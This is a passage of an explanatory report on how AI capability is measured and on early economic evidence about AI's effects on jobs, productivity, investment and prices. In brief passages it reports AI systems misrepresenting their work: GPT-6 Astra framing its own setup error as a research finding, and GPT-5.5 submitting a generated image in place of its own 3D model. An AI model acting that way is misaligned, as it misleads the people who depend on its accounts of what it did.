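Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The fit picks the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. Turning the formula round gives the horizon for any other success rate:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

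GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours early in 2026. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

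An employer who wants to leave AI unsupervised cares much more about the horizon at 99%. If half of the payslips an agent prepares are wrong, somebody has to check all of them. tdo (2025), who posted METR's results for GPT-5 in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, gives horizons for two success rates, 50% and 80%. That is enough to work out β, which is about 0.81, and then the rest of the curve:

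| Success rate | GPT-5's time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes |
| 95% | 4 minutes |
| 99% | 30 seconds |

The last three rows are extrapolations, and METR warns that its curve fits badly at the easy end. Models sometimes fail tasks that should be trivial, which flattens the whole curve. METR found that if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9, even though the model would have passed more tasks.

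The gap between the 50% and 99% horizons is large under other assumptions too. If GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and a curve shaped like GPT-5's, its 99% horizon is about 9 minutes. If it fails at a constant rate per minute of human work, its 99% horizon is 35 minutes.

The time horizon also works less well outside software. When the Center for AI Safety sorted RLI projects by how long the professionals had taken, models did no worse on the long ones. Models still couldn't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but they finished some digital art and coding in minutes that would have taken a person hours. A week-long horizon on METR's tasks therefore doesn't mean that AI can do half of everything that takes people a week.

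### Errors over many steps

Long tasks are hard partly because errors accumulate, as in the earlier example of a job whose 20 tasks all had to be right. If an agent gets each step of a ten-step job right 95% of the time, it completes about 60% of its jobs (0.95^10), assuming the errors are independent and nobody corrects them. To complete 99%, it would have to get each step right 99.9% of the time.

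Error correction can greatly increase the share of jobs an agent completes. Suppose a check after each step catches 80% of the errors, and the agent then tries that step once more. The chance of getting a step right rises to 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 98.8%, and the agent completes 89% of its jobs. If the check catches only half of the errors, the agent completes 77%, almost the same as if it had made half as many errors to begin with.

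Real errors often share a cause. An agent that misunderstands the brief, for example, may get several steps wrong. Shared causes make the simple calculation too pessimistic, because they concentrate failures in fewer jobs. They also make errors harder to correct, since the agent will probably check its work against the same misunderstanding. When Hong and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to run a small experiment on other models, it gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

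In the February edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) listed recovering from basic errors in long workflows as one of AI's weaknesses. The Center for AI Safety found that agents overrated their own work, and it improved their RLI results by adding a second agent as an independent critic. The critic inspects the product as a demanding client would, and the first agent revises it until the critic accepts it or the budget runs out.

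A person can also check the work, in which case a success rate far below 99% may be enough. The RLI's judges took 11 minutes on average to assess work that had typically taken a professional 11.5 hours. A client who tried Fable 5.2 first, and hired a freelancer only when it failed, could avoid hiring one for about two projects in five. Real clients would find checking harder than the judges did, because the judges could compare the AI's work with the professional's. The approach also fails when faults show up late, as they can in a tax return.

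### Leaked questions and faulty grading

SWE-bench Verified was for some time the standard test of AI programming. It gives a model a real bug report from an open-source project and runs automated tests on the model's fix. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value. According to Epoch AI's September page *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI had found that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions.

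The two faults push scores in opposite directions, so adding or subtracting a few points can't make the total accurate. They also interact, because a model that has memorized the published answer has the best chance of passing a test that wrongly rejects other correct fixes. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may partly reflect better recall of published answers.

Keeping tasks secret helps prevent them from leaking into training data. Mazeika and colleagues published only 10 of their 240 projects. About 15% of METR's tasks were public in March. When METR excluded them, the 50% horizon hardly changed for most models, but for Opus 4.6 it fell from 12 hours to about 7. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR traced the drop to a few optimisation problems of a kind that Opus 4.6 generally does well. A leak therefore probably didn't cause the drop, but it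 shows that a few tasks can change the result a lot.

AI graders also make errors. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the RLI and tuned it to match human verdicts on older models, but it scored newer models far too high. It gave GPT-5.5 17.9%, while people gave it 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that came from an image generator and not from its own crude 3D model, which a judge would notice only by opening the 3D file. The automated judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for comparing them.

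Such faults are common. Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October. It verified one, found three flawed and had too little information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

### Running out of hard tasks

Once a model passes nearly all of a benchmark, the benchmark can't show how much better the next model is. Sarma and colleagues say that leading benchmarks often reach this point, called saturation, within two years of release.

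In early 2026, METR's tasks were too short to measure Opus 4.6's time horizon precisely. The longest took people less than 30 hours, so very few tasks could show where the model would begin to fail. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the estimate was 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

METR's November update adds much longer tasks, but timing them requires somebody to spend a week or more on each. Researchers can instead estimate the length, though METR's own analysis suggests that these estimates are often wrong by a factor of two or three, and that one in five is off by more than a factor of four. The tasks that look longest are also likely to be ones whose length was overestimated, which makes the best models' horizons look longer than they are. The "working week" for GPT-6 Astra is therefore best read as a rough estimate.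 The trend is more certain, because the horizon has grown so much that even a twofold error would amount to less than four months of progress at the current rate.

### Passing tests and acceptable work

Maintainers may reject code that passes every automated test because it ignores the project's conventions, duplicates existing code, or is so tangled that nobody wants to maintain it. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months* reports that human maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench. At that rate, a model that passes the tests on 80% of the problems would produce acceptable work on only 40%.

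In October 2026, the coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0, which grades a code change by whether the project's maintainer would accept it into the project. In Anthropic's November comparison, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, Opus 5.5 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1%. The previous Fable model, 5.1, had scored 32.4%.

These scores may help explain why firms that adopted AI agents wrote much more code but did not clearly finish more software. An agent can save a programmer many hours even if maintainers would reject half its work, but it also gives reviewers more to read.

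### Tasks that are easy to grade

Benchmarks tend to test AI on its strengths, because designers like tasks that a computer can check, and reinforcement learning works best on those tasks.

METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The same models complete week-long programming tasks half the time. However, these results cover only two kinds of judgement task, and METR's staff may have particular tastes.

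Upwork ran its own test on 322 jobs that freelancers had already completed to the client's satisfaction. Other freelancers wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each job. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You* points out that the jobs were the kind most favourable to automation, so the results are closer to an upper limit than to an average for Upwork's market.

Selection can also make a benchmark too hard. APEX-Agents tests AI on work from investment banking, consulting and law. Professionals wrote its tasks, and language models were then used to help make them harder. Epoch AI says it is unclear how far this took the tasks away from normal work. A low score on a test like this may therefore be a poor guide to how well AI would do ordinary work in these fields.

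### Tools and computing budgets

A model's score depends on the tools, time and money it is given. In the original RLI paper, GPT-5 completed 1.7% of projects when it worked through text commands, but 0.8% when it had to operate a screen, mouse and keyboard. By July the Center for AI Safety was giving agents a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, a powerful graphics processor where necessary, and the critic described above. Some of the rise in RLI scores since October 2025 is therefore due to better equipment. The rise is still real, because a business could use the same equipment.

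How long a model thinks can matter as much as which model it is. Brandrums reports that Fable 5 scored 11.5% on the Diamond version of FrontierCode at its lowest effort setting and 30.9% at a much higher one. But more thinking takes more time and money. O’Shei (2026) calculates in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that Fable 5.2 needed an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task to lead one widely used index. A 45-minute wait is fine for work that can run overnight, but not for answering a customer on the phone.

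In the RLI test, the Center for AI Safety capped Fable 5's spending at $150 per project. If every project had reached the cap, the total would have come to about $950 for each of its 38 successes, well above the professionals' average price of $633. The actual cost was lower, because the Center set the cap high enough for most projects to finish without reaching it. But half of the projects had cost $200 or less when a person did them, so even a success may not have saved much on small jobs.

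Safety measures also affect scores. Fable 5 refuses some requests about cybersecurity and biology or passes them to an older model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that testers had to either count a refusal as a failure or let the older model answer. Artificial Analysis, which runs the index that O'Shei discusses, found that Fable 5 passed about 8% of the tasks to the older model, so this choice alone could change a score by several points.

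### What an average hides

GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's overall capability index when it came out, scoring 166 to Fable 5.1's 164. Lee splits the index by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167. A company that chose a programming model by the overall ranking would have picked the weaker one.

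A low average score can hide strong performance on particular kinds of work. When the best RLI score was 2.5%, the tested agents had already matched or beaten professionals on several audio jobs, such as making sound effects for a video game, and on some logos and advertisements. If freelancers lost 2.5% of their work evenly, they would barely notice, but if the same total loss fell on people who make sound effects, they could lose most of their work. The jaggedness index also doesn't show which people do the kinds of work AI is best at.

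High averages can hide gaps in the same way. An MIT study covered by Fortune (2026) found that models did better on text-based tasks from construction and maintenance jobs than on those from legal and IT jobs. These tasks don't measure the ability to lay bricks, which is the main part of a bricklayer's job. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) thinks that Fable 5.2 is almost as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He writes that the gaps are harder to describe than they used to be because they are no longer simple errors.

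### How well scores predict effects

Benchmarks are better for ranking models than for predicting how much effect they will have. The early-2025 models in METR's first developer trial did well on coding benchmarks, but experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks with them than without them.

One remedy is to test AI on a particular organisation's work and judge it by that organisation's standards. Hong and colleagues gave six models 11 tasks from their own jobs at Epoch AI, such as designing a graphic and planning a research project. The best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. That score overstates how much of the staff's work the models could replace, because colleagues would have rejected the work or sent it back in every case, and somebody would have had to find and fix the mistakes. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra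 at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the newest models still didn't meet the standard for employees. Epoch is small and does unusual work, so other employers might get different results.

Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on its first attempt, so Epoch dropped chart-making from the test and now partly automates it in its daily work. The 65% figure therefore excludes the task that AI did best.

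If other work follows this pattern, AI will change little about a task until its output is good enough to accept, and then a lot. The RLI's results look somewhat like this. In 2025 its judges also compared the agents with one another and found that newer models generally did better work, although none completed more than 2.5% of the projects. A year later, Fable's completion rate rose from 17.9% to 41.3% from one version to the next.

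## Employment, productivity and investment in national data

AI can affect national data in several ways. Using it may change how many people an employer needs and how much they produce. Building data centres takes money, chips and electricity, whether or not the AI they run proves useful. People who expect AI to succeed may buy shares or put off hiring before it has done any work for them. Only the effects of using AI are direct evidence of what today's uneven systems can do, and so far they are the hardest to find.

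### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence that AI affects jobs comes from the payroll company ADP, whose clients employ more than 26 million Americans. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), first released in August 2025 and revised a year later, tracks the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample includes 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month.

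One study sorted occupations into five groups by their exposure to language models. Software development and customer service rank high, while nursing aides rank low. The study then compared workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups with those of the same age in the other three.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of these young workers fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. If employment in the more exposed occupations had grown at the same rate, it would have reached 110% of its starting level. It was at 89%, which is 19% lower (89/110 = 0.81). The same calculation with data up to July 2025 gave a shortfall of 15%.

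Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. This is evidence against a general slump in demand for software or customer service, which should have hurt older workers too.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. Departures from jobs became rarer in every group, and for young workers the drop was no smaller in highly exposed occupations than in those with little exposure. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) found the same mechanism in unemployment. Since late 2022, unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations, especially among the young, because people take longer to find a new job, not because they lose jobs more often.

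Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records of what people ask Claude to do, which are sorted into requests that hand a task over and requests for help with it. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people mainly hand tasks over, and was flat or rising where they mainly ask for help. One possible reason is that AI is good at tasks that rely on written knowledge, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, and worse at tasks that rely on experience. Base pay hardly changed, though the data exclude bonuses and shares.

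Even if AI caused the whole gap, the effect on total employment would be small, though it would be large for people hoping to start a career in an office. About 57% of the young workers were in the more exposed occupations in 2022, so a gap of 21 percentage points there amounts to 12% of young people's employment. Since workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, that is at most 1.2% of all its jobs, and some of those affected will have found other work. Total employment at these firms grew by 6%, and by 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

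### How much of the gap is due to AI

Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these results as descriptive facts, not as estimates of what AI caused, and they give several reasons for caution.

Exposed and less exposed occupations were already moving apart before ChatGPT. During the pandemic, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, and it has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise. The other 17 are harder to explain as a return to normal, which should have stopped in late 2022, when employment was back at its earlier level. Even so, the pandemic rise makes the evidence on timing weaker than it first looked. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) wrote in their November 2025 version that exposure had not meaningfully predicted young people's employment in earlier years.

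Education matters even more. The table shows how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind the least exposed fifth, after adjusting for various other differences between occupations:

| Adjusted for | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
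| All three | −8.0 (not significant) |

The right figure depends on why education makes a difference. If AI is best at what universities teach, adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect, and the larger, unadjusted figure is closer to the truth. If graduates are struggling for some other reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the unadjusted figure includes harm that AI didn't cause. These explanations are hard to separate in the data because no occupation in the fifth least exposed to AI has more than 35% graduates.

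The results also depend on the statistical method. Earlier versions led with estimates that compared workers within the same firm, first showing a 13% decline and later 16%. These estimates changed more than the raw figures did when Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved how they matched job titles to occupations. The revised paper instead leads with the simple 19% figure, which requires no statistical model but adjusts for nothing, so the 13%, 16% and 19% are not a single rising series.

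The ADP sample has too many large firms and too many occupations exposed to AI. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was 2.2 points from 2022 to 2024 and could plausibly be zero, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP data for about the same period. The two sources give similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 21.3 points in the survey and 23.1 in the ADP data. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed occupations growing much faster than the rest. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain some of the difference, and some young people may have gone to small new firms that the ADP sample misses.

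The pattern in white-collar industries therefore seems real, but its size nationwide and AI's share of it are uncertain. Employers might also be hiring fewer juniors because of what they expect AI to do next year, and payroll data can't distinguish these employers from those already using AI to do the work.

### Studies that find little or no effect

In spring 2026, several business leaders warned that the year's graduates would struggle to find work. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) checked this against the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the official US unemployment rate. The paper looked at people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who had left education. Graduate unemployment is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so the paper compared the summer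 of 2026 with earlier summers.

Fairlie and Wu found no jump in unemployment among young graduates, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or with young people without a degree. The official rate leaves out people who want a job but aren't actively looking. Including them added almost two percentage points to the rate, but there was still no significant increase. Fairlie and Wu did find some sign that unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations that allow remote work.

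The Budget Lab at Yale University's first analysis measured how the mix of occupations across the whole labour market changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. It found stability, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, whereas large-scale automation by AI should have reduced the number of people working in the occupations most at risk. The Budget Lab's analysis of October 14, 2026 again found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

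For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark in late 2023 and 2024. They asked whether the workers used chatbots and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Workers reported saving about 3% of their time, but their earnings and hours had not changed. The first version of the paper could rule out an average effect larger than 1%. This evidence is more direct than an exposure rating because it records who used AI, but the surveys predate agents that can do long pieces of work.

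### Why the answers differ

| Study | People | Data | Comparison | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Ages 22 to 25 in exposed occupations | Payrolls of ADP's clients | Same age, less exposed occupations | Employment 19% short |
| Kaymak | Workers in exposed occupations | Moves in and out of unemployment | Less exposed occupations | Slower job finding |
| Fairlie and Wu | Recent graduates | National household survey | Earlier summers, older graduates, young non-graduates | No significant rise in unemployment |
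| Yale Budget Lab, first analysis | All workers | Mix of occupations | Earlier changes in the mix | Stability |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Workers in 11 exposed occupations | Danish surveys and official records | Workers and workplaces that use chatbots less | No change in pay or hours |

These findings conflict less than they seem to. A graduate who would once have become a junior programmer might now manage a shop instead. The payroll study would then show one fewer worker in an exposed occupation, while the unemployment survey would still count the graduate as employed. If this happens often, employment in exposed occupations falls without a rise in graduate unemployment. The graduate may still be worse off, for example because the job pays less or teaches fewer useful skills.

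The choice of age group matters because job losses among young workers barely show up in totals for all workers. At most 1.2% of the jobs in the ADP sample are missing, and that loss is spread over more than three years and many occupations, so it would hardly change a measure of the entire occupational mix. Yale's result is therefore good evidence against mass displacement, but it does little to rule out an effect on people starting their careers.

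The comparison group can also hide an effect. Fairlie and Wu compare young graduates with older ones and with young people who have no degree. If AI makes it harder for all of them to find work, the differences between them may not change. Comparing with earlier years can likewise understate a gradual effect. Suppose AI had added nothing to graduate unemployment in the summer of 2022, one percentage point in 2023, two in 2024, three in 2025 and four in 2026. Comparing 2026 with the average of the previous four summers would show an increase of 2.5 points instead of four.

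Each data source also misses some people. National surveys cover everyone in principle, but they include few young workers in any one occupation, so their estimates are noisy. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses unemployment insurance claims, which record layoffs well. But graduates who have never had a job usually can't claim, and they are the most affected if firms adjust mainly by not hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the California results as suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed workers with degrees, a pattern they don't see at ADP's clients.

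Together, the studies make it fairly likely that AI has reduced hiring of young people in some white-collar occupations, and unlikely that it has yet changed national employment by much. Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve similarly call the labour market effects small and somewhat mixed in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (November 2026), and think most of the transition is still to come.

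### How many people and firms use AI

Adoption limits how much the use of AI can affect output and employment. The share of American workers using generative AI at work rose from 31% to 41% in the year to November 2025, according to an estimate in The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. Fruits and Stout (2026) point out in *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* that adoption has been faster than it was for personal computers or the internet at a comparable stage.

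Most of this use is light. Only about 10% of workers use AI at work every day, according to 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the Federal Reserve paper. Firms tend to use it in a few departments, such as IT, marketing or finance, and relatively little in research and development, which may be where it could do the most for long-run growth.

Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that a Census Bureau survey put adoption at about 18% of firms at the end of 2025, and more recently at about 20%. Other surveys give 58% to 78%. Part of the difference comes from the wording of the question, since a manager may answer no to "using AI to produce goods or services" even if half the staff use a chatbot. Another part comes from whether firms are weighted by their number of workers. Suppose 10% of 90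 small firms with 5 workers each use AI, as do 80% of 10 large firms with 500 workers each. Then 17% of firms use AI and those firms employ 74% of the workers, but neither figure measures how much work the AI does.

*AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), which reports an August 2026 survey of American executives, similarly describes adoption as widespread but shallow. Executives think AI has made their firms more productive, but the measured gains are smaller than they perceive. The developers in METR's study made the same kind of mistake about their own speed. The gains seem to come more from new products and extra demand than from cutting costs, which may be one reason there have been few layoffs.

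### Spending on data centres

Spending on AI is much easier to see in the statistics. Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet together invested about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) expects them to invest over $800 billion in 2026. For the first time, that would exceed the cash their businesses bring in, so they increasingly depend on leases, partners and debt. He projects that the buildout will average 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, more than canals, railways, electrification or motorways took at their height.

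That projection assumes that developers finish the data centres they plan. They announced plans for over $1 trillion of new data centres in 2025, up from nearly $300 billion in 2024. But 金融界 reports that the wait for some gas turbines has grown from two years to more than five, and that some local governments have restricted projects because of the power and water they need.

Spending on data centres raises American GDP by far less than the amount spent. GDP measures what a country produces, so when an American company buys a $30,000 chip from Taiwan, investment rises by $30,000, imports rise by $30,000 and GDP doesn't change. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) estimates that by the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and the equipment in them was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. He assumes that three quarters of this went on imports, which leaves about 0.3% of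 GDP for American producers.

Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, put the spending into the Federal Reserve staff's main forecasting model, which accounts for the central bank's response. With the economy already near full employment, extra demand leads to higher interest rates, which reduce other investment such as housing.

| Scenario | Effect on GDP | Effect on unemployment |
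|---|---|---|
| Data centres only, third quarter of 2026 | +0.3% | −0.1 points |
| Data centres and share gains, third quarter of 2026 | +0.6% | −0.3 points |
| Data-centre spending levels off at 1.6% of GDP, end of 2028 | +0.45% | −0.25 points |
| Data-centre spending keeps growing by 0.5% of GDP a year, end of 2028 | +0.7% | −0.35 points |

These figures leave out any benefit from using AI. They are also sensitive to the share of data-centre spending that goes to imports. Carollo and colleagues put that share at about half, which would double the direct contribution to GDP, although the central bank would probably offset some of the increase.

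Other kinds of investment have meanwhile fallen. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres dropped from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, and construction of factories fell by 22% in the year before Furman wrote. He doesn't estimate how much of this decline came from data centres taking money, workers and materials. If much of it did, gross spending on AI greatly overstates what the boom adds to the economy.

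AI has already had a large effect on the economy through data centres, which have changed what the construction, chip and power industries build. But companies are building them partly for much better AI than today's. If investors are paying for AGI, their spending reflects what they expect AGI to be worth, and is weak evidence of what AI systems with uneven abilities can do before it arrives.

### Chip prices and inflation

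AI has so far raised some prices, because data centres compete with other buyers for chips and electricity. PBS's *Massive data center buildout poses latest inflation threat for consumers* (2026) reported in July that memory chips, processors, other equipment and electricity had become more expensive. In theory, AI should eventually lower prices by making production cheaper.

Prices for a group of consumer goods that usually get cheaper, including computers, cameras and software, rose by nearly 8% in the year to March 2026, after falling by about 3% a year for three years, 金融界 reports. Memory stick prices rose by 70%, according to Dolan's *AI frenzy stokes inflation heat too*.

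AI has had a visible but limited effect on overall inflation. The Richmond Fed's *AI imprint on prices and inflation* reports that software and accessories, which make up just over 1% of consumer spending, at one point added a record 0.15 percentage points to annual inflation. Some of that may be measurement error. When a company adds an AI assistant to its software and raises the price, statisticians record a price increase, although customers are getting a different product. If customers value the assistant, official figures overstate inflation and understate output.

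The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) found no evidence yet that AI is lowering inflation. AI may still be cutting costs at some firms without lowering inflation, because demand for chips affects prices immediately, while savings in an accounts department may take years to reach customers, if the firm passes them on at all.

### AI share prices

In Furman's simulation, data centres raise GDP by 0.3%. Including the rise in share prices, which reflects expectations about AI, doubles the gain to 0.6%, because people who feel richer spend more. Seven companies account for about two fifths of the increase in the value of American listed companies since ChatGPT came out. Their value more than tripled, while the rest of the market rose by about half.

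Some of this wealth disappeared in the autumn. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite index fell by 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). 24/7 Wall St. reported that an index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

Furman estimates that if the data-centre boom ended and all the share gains attributed to AI vanished, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after. That would fall well short of a recession, and the autumn's losses were much smaller than those in this scenario. A severe fall could do more damage than the model allows for. The largest companies now invest more than the cash they bring in, so they can keep building only if investors and lenders fund them.

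Share prices are poor evidence of how useful AI is. They depend on what investors expect companies to earn, so they can fall because interest rates rise, because competition will pass the benefits of AI to customers, or because data centres cost too much. According to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow construction. Investors could have all these worries without AI having got worse at anything. Similarly, the earlier boom in share prices did not prove that AI was making the economy more productive.

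### Measured productivity

Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI's effect on aggregate productivity appears small so far. American productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but they conclude that most of the pickup began before generative AI was widely used.

Other causes can raise average productivity without anyone working better. The Nightly points to tighter immigration policy, which has removed many workers from farming and construction, where output per worker is relatively low. Suppose nine workers each produce $100 an hour and a tenth worker produces $40. The average is $94. If the tenth worker leaves, the average rises by 6% to $100, although nobody has become more productive and total output has fallen.

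A small effect of AI would be nearly impossible to see in national data. Korinek and colleagues' estimates of AI use for mid-2026 imply a total productivity gain of about 0.3%. Spread over the three and a half years since ChatGPT came out, that is less than 0.1 percentage points a year, much smaller than ordinary fluctuations and later corrections to the statistics. The data are therefore consistent with a small gain or none, but hard to reconcile with a very large one.

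Differences between industries might be more revealing, but the American national accounts do not measure AI separately. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, tried to estimate its effect indirectly. The main analysis found that AI raises productivity and is associated with a shift towards younger and less educated workers. The age shift is the opposite of what the payroll study would suggest. The results were less robust under different assumptions about when AI became widespread.

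### The productivity J-curve

Productivity may also lag behind the technology. To benefit from a general-purpose technology, firms have to retrain people, redesign their work and build new data and software. This is an investment, but accountants mostly record it as an ordinary cost. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) shows that official figures therefore understate productivity while firms are investing and overstate its growth later, when the benefits arrive. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly like the letter J.

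In a hypothetical firm, 100 workers each produce one unit a year. The firm moves some of them from production to reorganising the business around AI, and the reorganisation gradually makes everyone more productive. "Full output" counts both the units produced and the reorganisation work, which is valued at what those workers would otherwise have produced.

| Year | Workers reorganising | Output per producing worker | Measured output | Full output |
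|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.00 | 96 | 100 |
| 2 | 8 | 1.00 | 92 | 100 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.05 | 96.6 | 105 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.10 | 107.8 | 110 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.12 | 112 | 112 |

In year 2 the firm's measured productivity is 8% lower than at the start, although its workers are just as productive. Between years 3 and 4, measured output rises by almost 12% and full output by less than 5%. Measured output grows faster because six people have returned to producing things that statisticians count.

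The example contains two delays. In years 1 and 2 the benefits do not exist yet, so better statistics would not show them. In year 3 workers are already 5% more productive, but the official figures do not show this gain because measured output is still below its starting level.

Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Federal Reserve's blog, applied the idea to AI and suggested that the economy might be near the bottom of the curve. Ma (2026) reported in February that others were debating whether the upturn had begun. The theory is plausible because it fits the history of electricity and computers. But it is also convenient for anyone sure that AI will be important, because a period with no gains looks the same whether or not large gains are coming.

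The J-curve could be hiding a modest benefit from AI, but probably not a large one. To lower measured growth by one percentage point a year, unrecorded investment would have to increase by about 1% of GDP every year. In a $30 trillion economy, that is an extra $300 billion in the first year, $600 billion in the second and $900 billion in the third. By the third year, firms would be spending more on reorganising themselves than the country spends on data centres and their equipment, which seems too much when only a tenth of workers use AI daily. Hiding a gain of 0.1 points a year would take only a tenth as much unrecorded investment, which is quite possible.

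### How to tell a lag from a small effect

Comparing individual firms could help distinguish a delayed effect from a small one. If reorganisation takes time, firms that adopted AI early and changed how they work should by now be pulling ahead of similar firms that adopted it recently, perhaps after first falling behind. If AI's effect is small, early adopters should gain little however long they wait. Researchers would have to choose which firms to compare carefully, because well-run companies tend to adopt new technology first and would probably have grown faster anyway.

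The J-curve explanation assumes that firms are putting a lot of staff time into training and redesigning their work. A firm that has only bought chatbot subscriptions has made little of this hidden investment, so it can't expect a large return from it. The light use that Baslandze and colleagues describe suggests that many firms are in this position. They may still gain later, but they would have to start reorganising first.

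Finished output is a better guide to productivity than activity. Software firms adopted AI early and use it heavily, but Chen and Stratton found that these firms wrote much more code without clearly completing more projects. If code review is the obstacle, completed work should increase once firms have reorganised it, but not if most of the extra code had little value.

Improvements in AI models make all of these tests harder to interpret. A jump in productivity in 2027 might come partly from firms learning to use the AI of 2024 and partly from newer models that can do more. Comparing firms that use the same new model but began reorganising at different times would help to separate these effects. If firms that began in 2023 still produce no more per worker by 2028 than similar firms that have barely changed, the J-curve will be hard to defend.

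## Security tests in cyber attack, biology and persuasion

Governments and AI companies test models directly for dangerous abilities, because national statistics don't cover attacks that nobody has tried yet. In cyber attack tests, an AI agent tries to break into a simulated network on its own. In biology tests, researchers mostly measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with AI than without it. In persuasion tests, models talk to thousands of volunteers, and researchers check whether the volunteers change their minds.

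### How cyber ranges work

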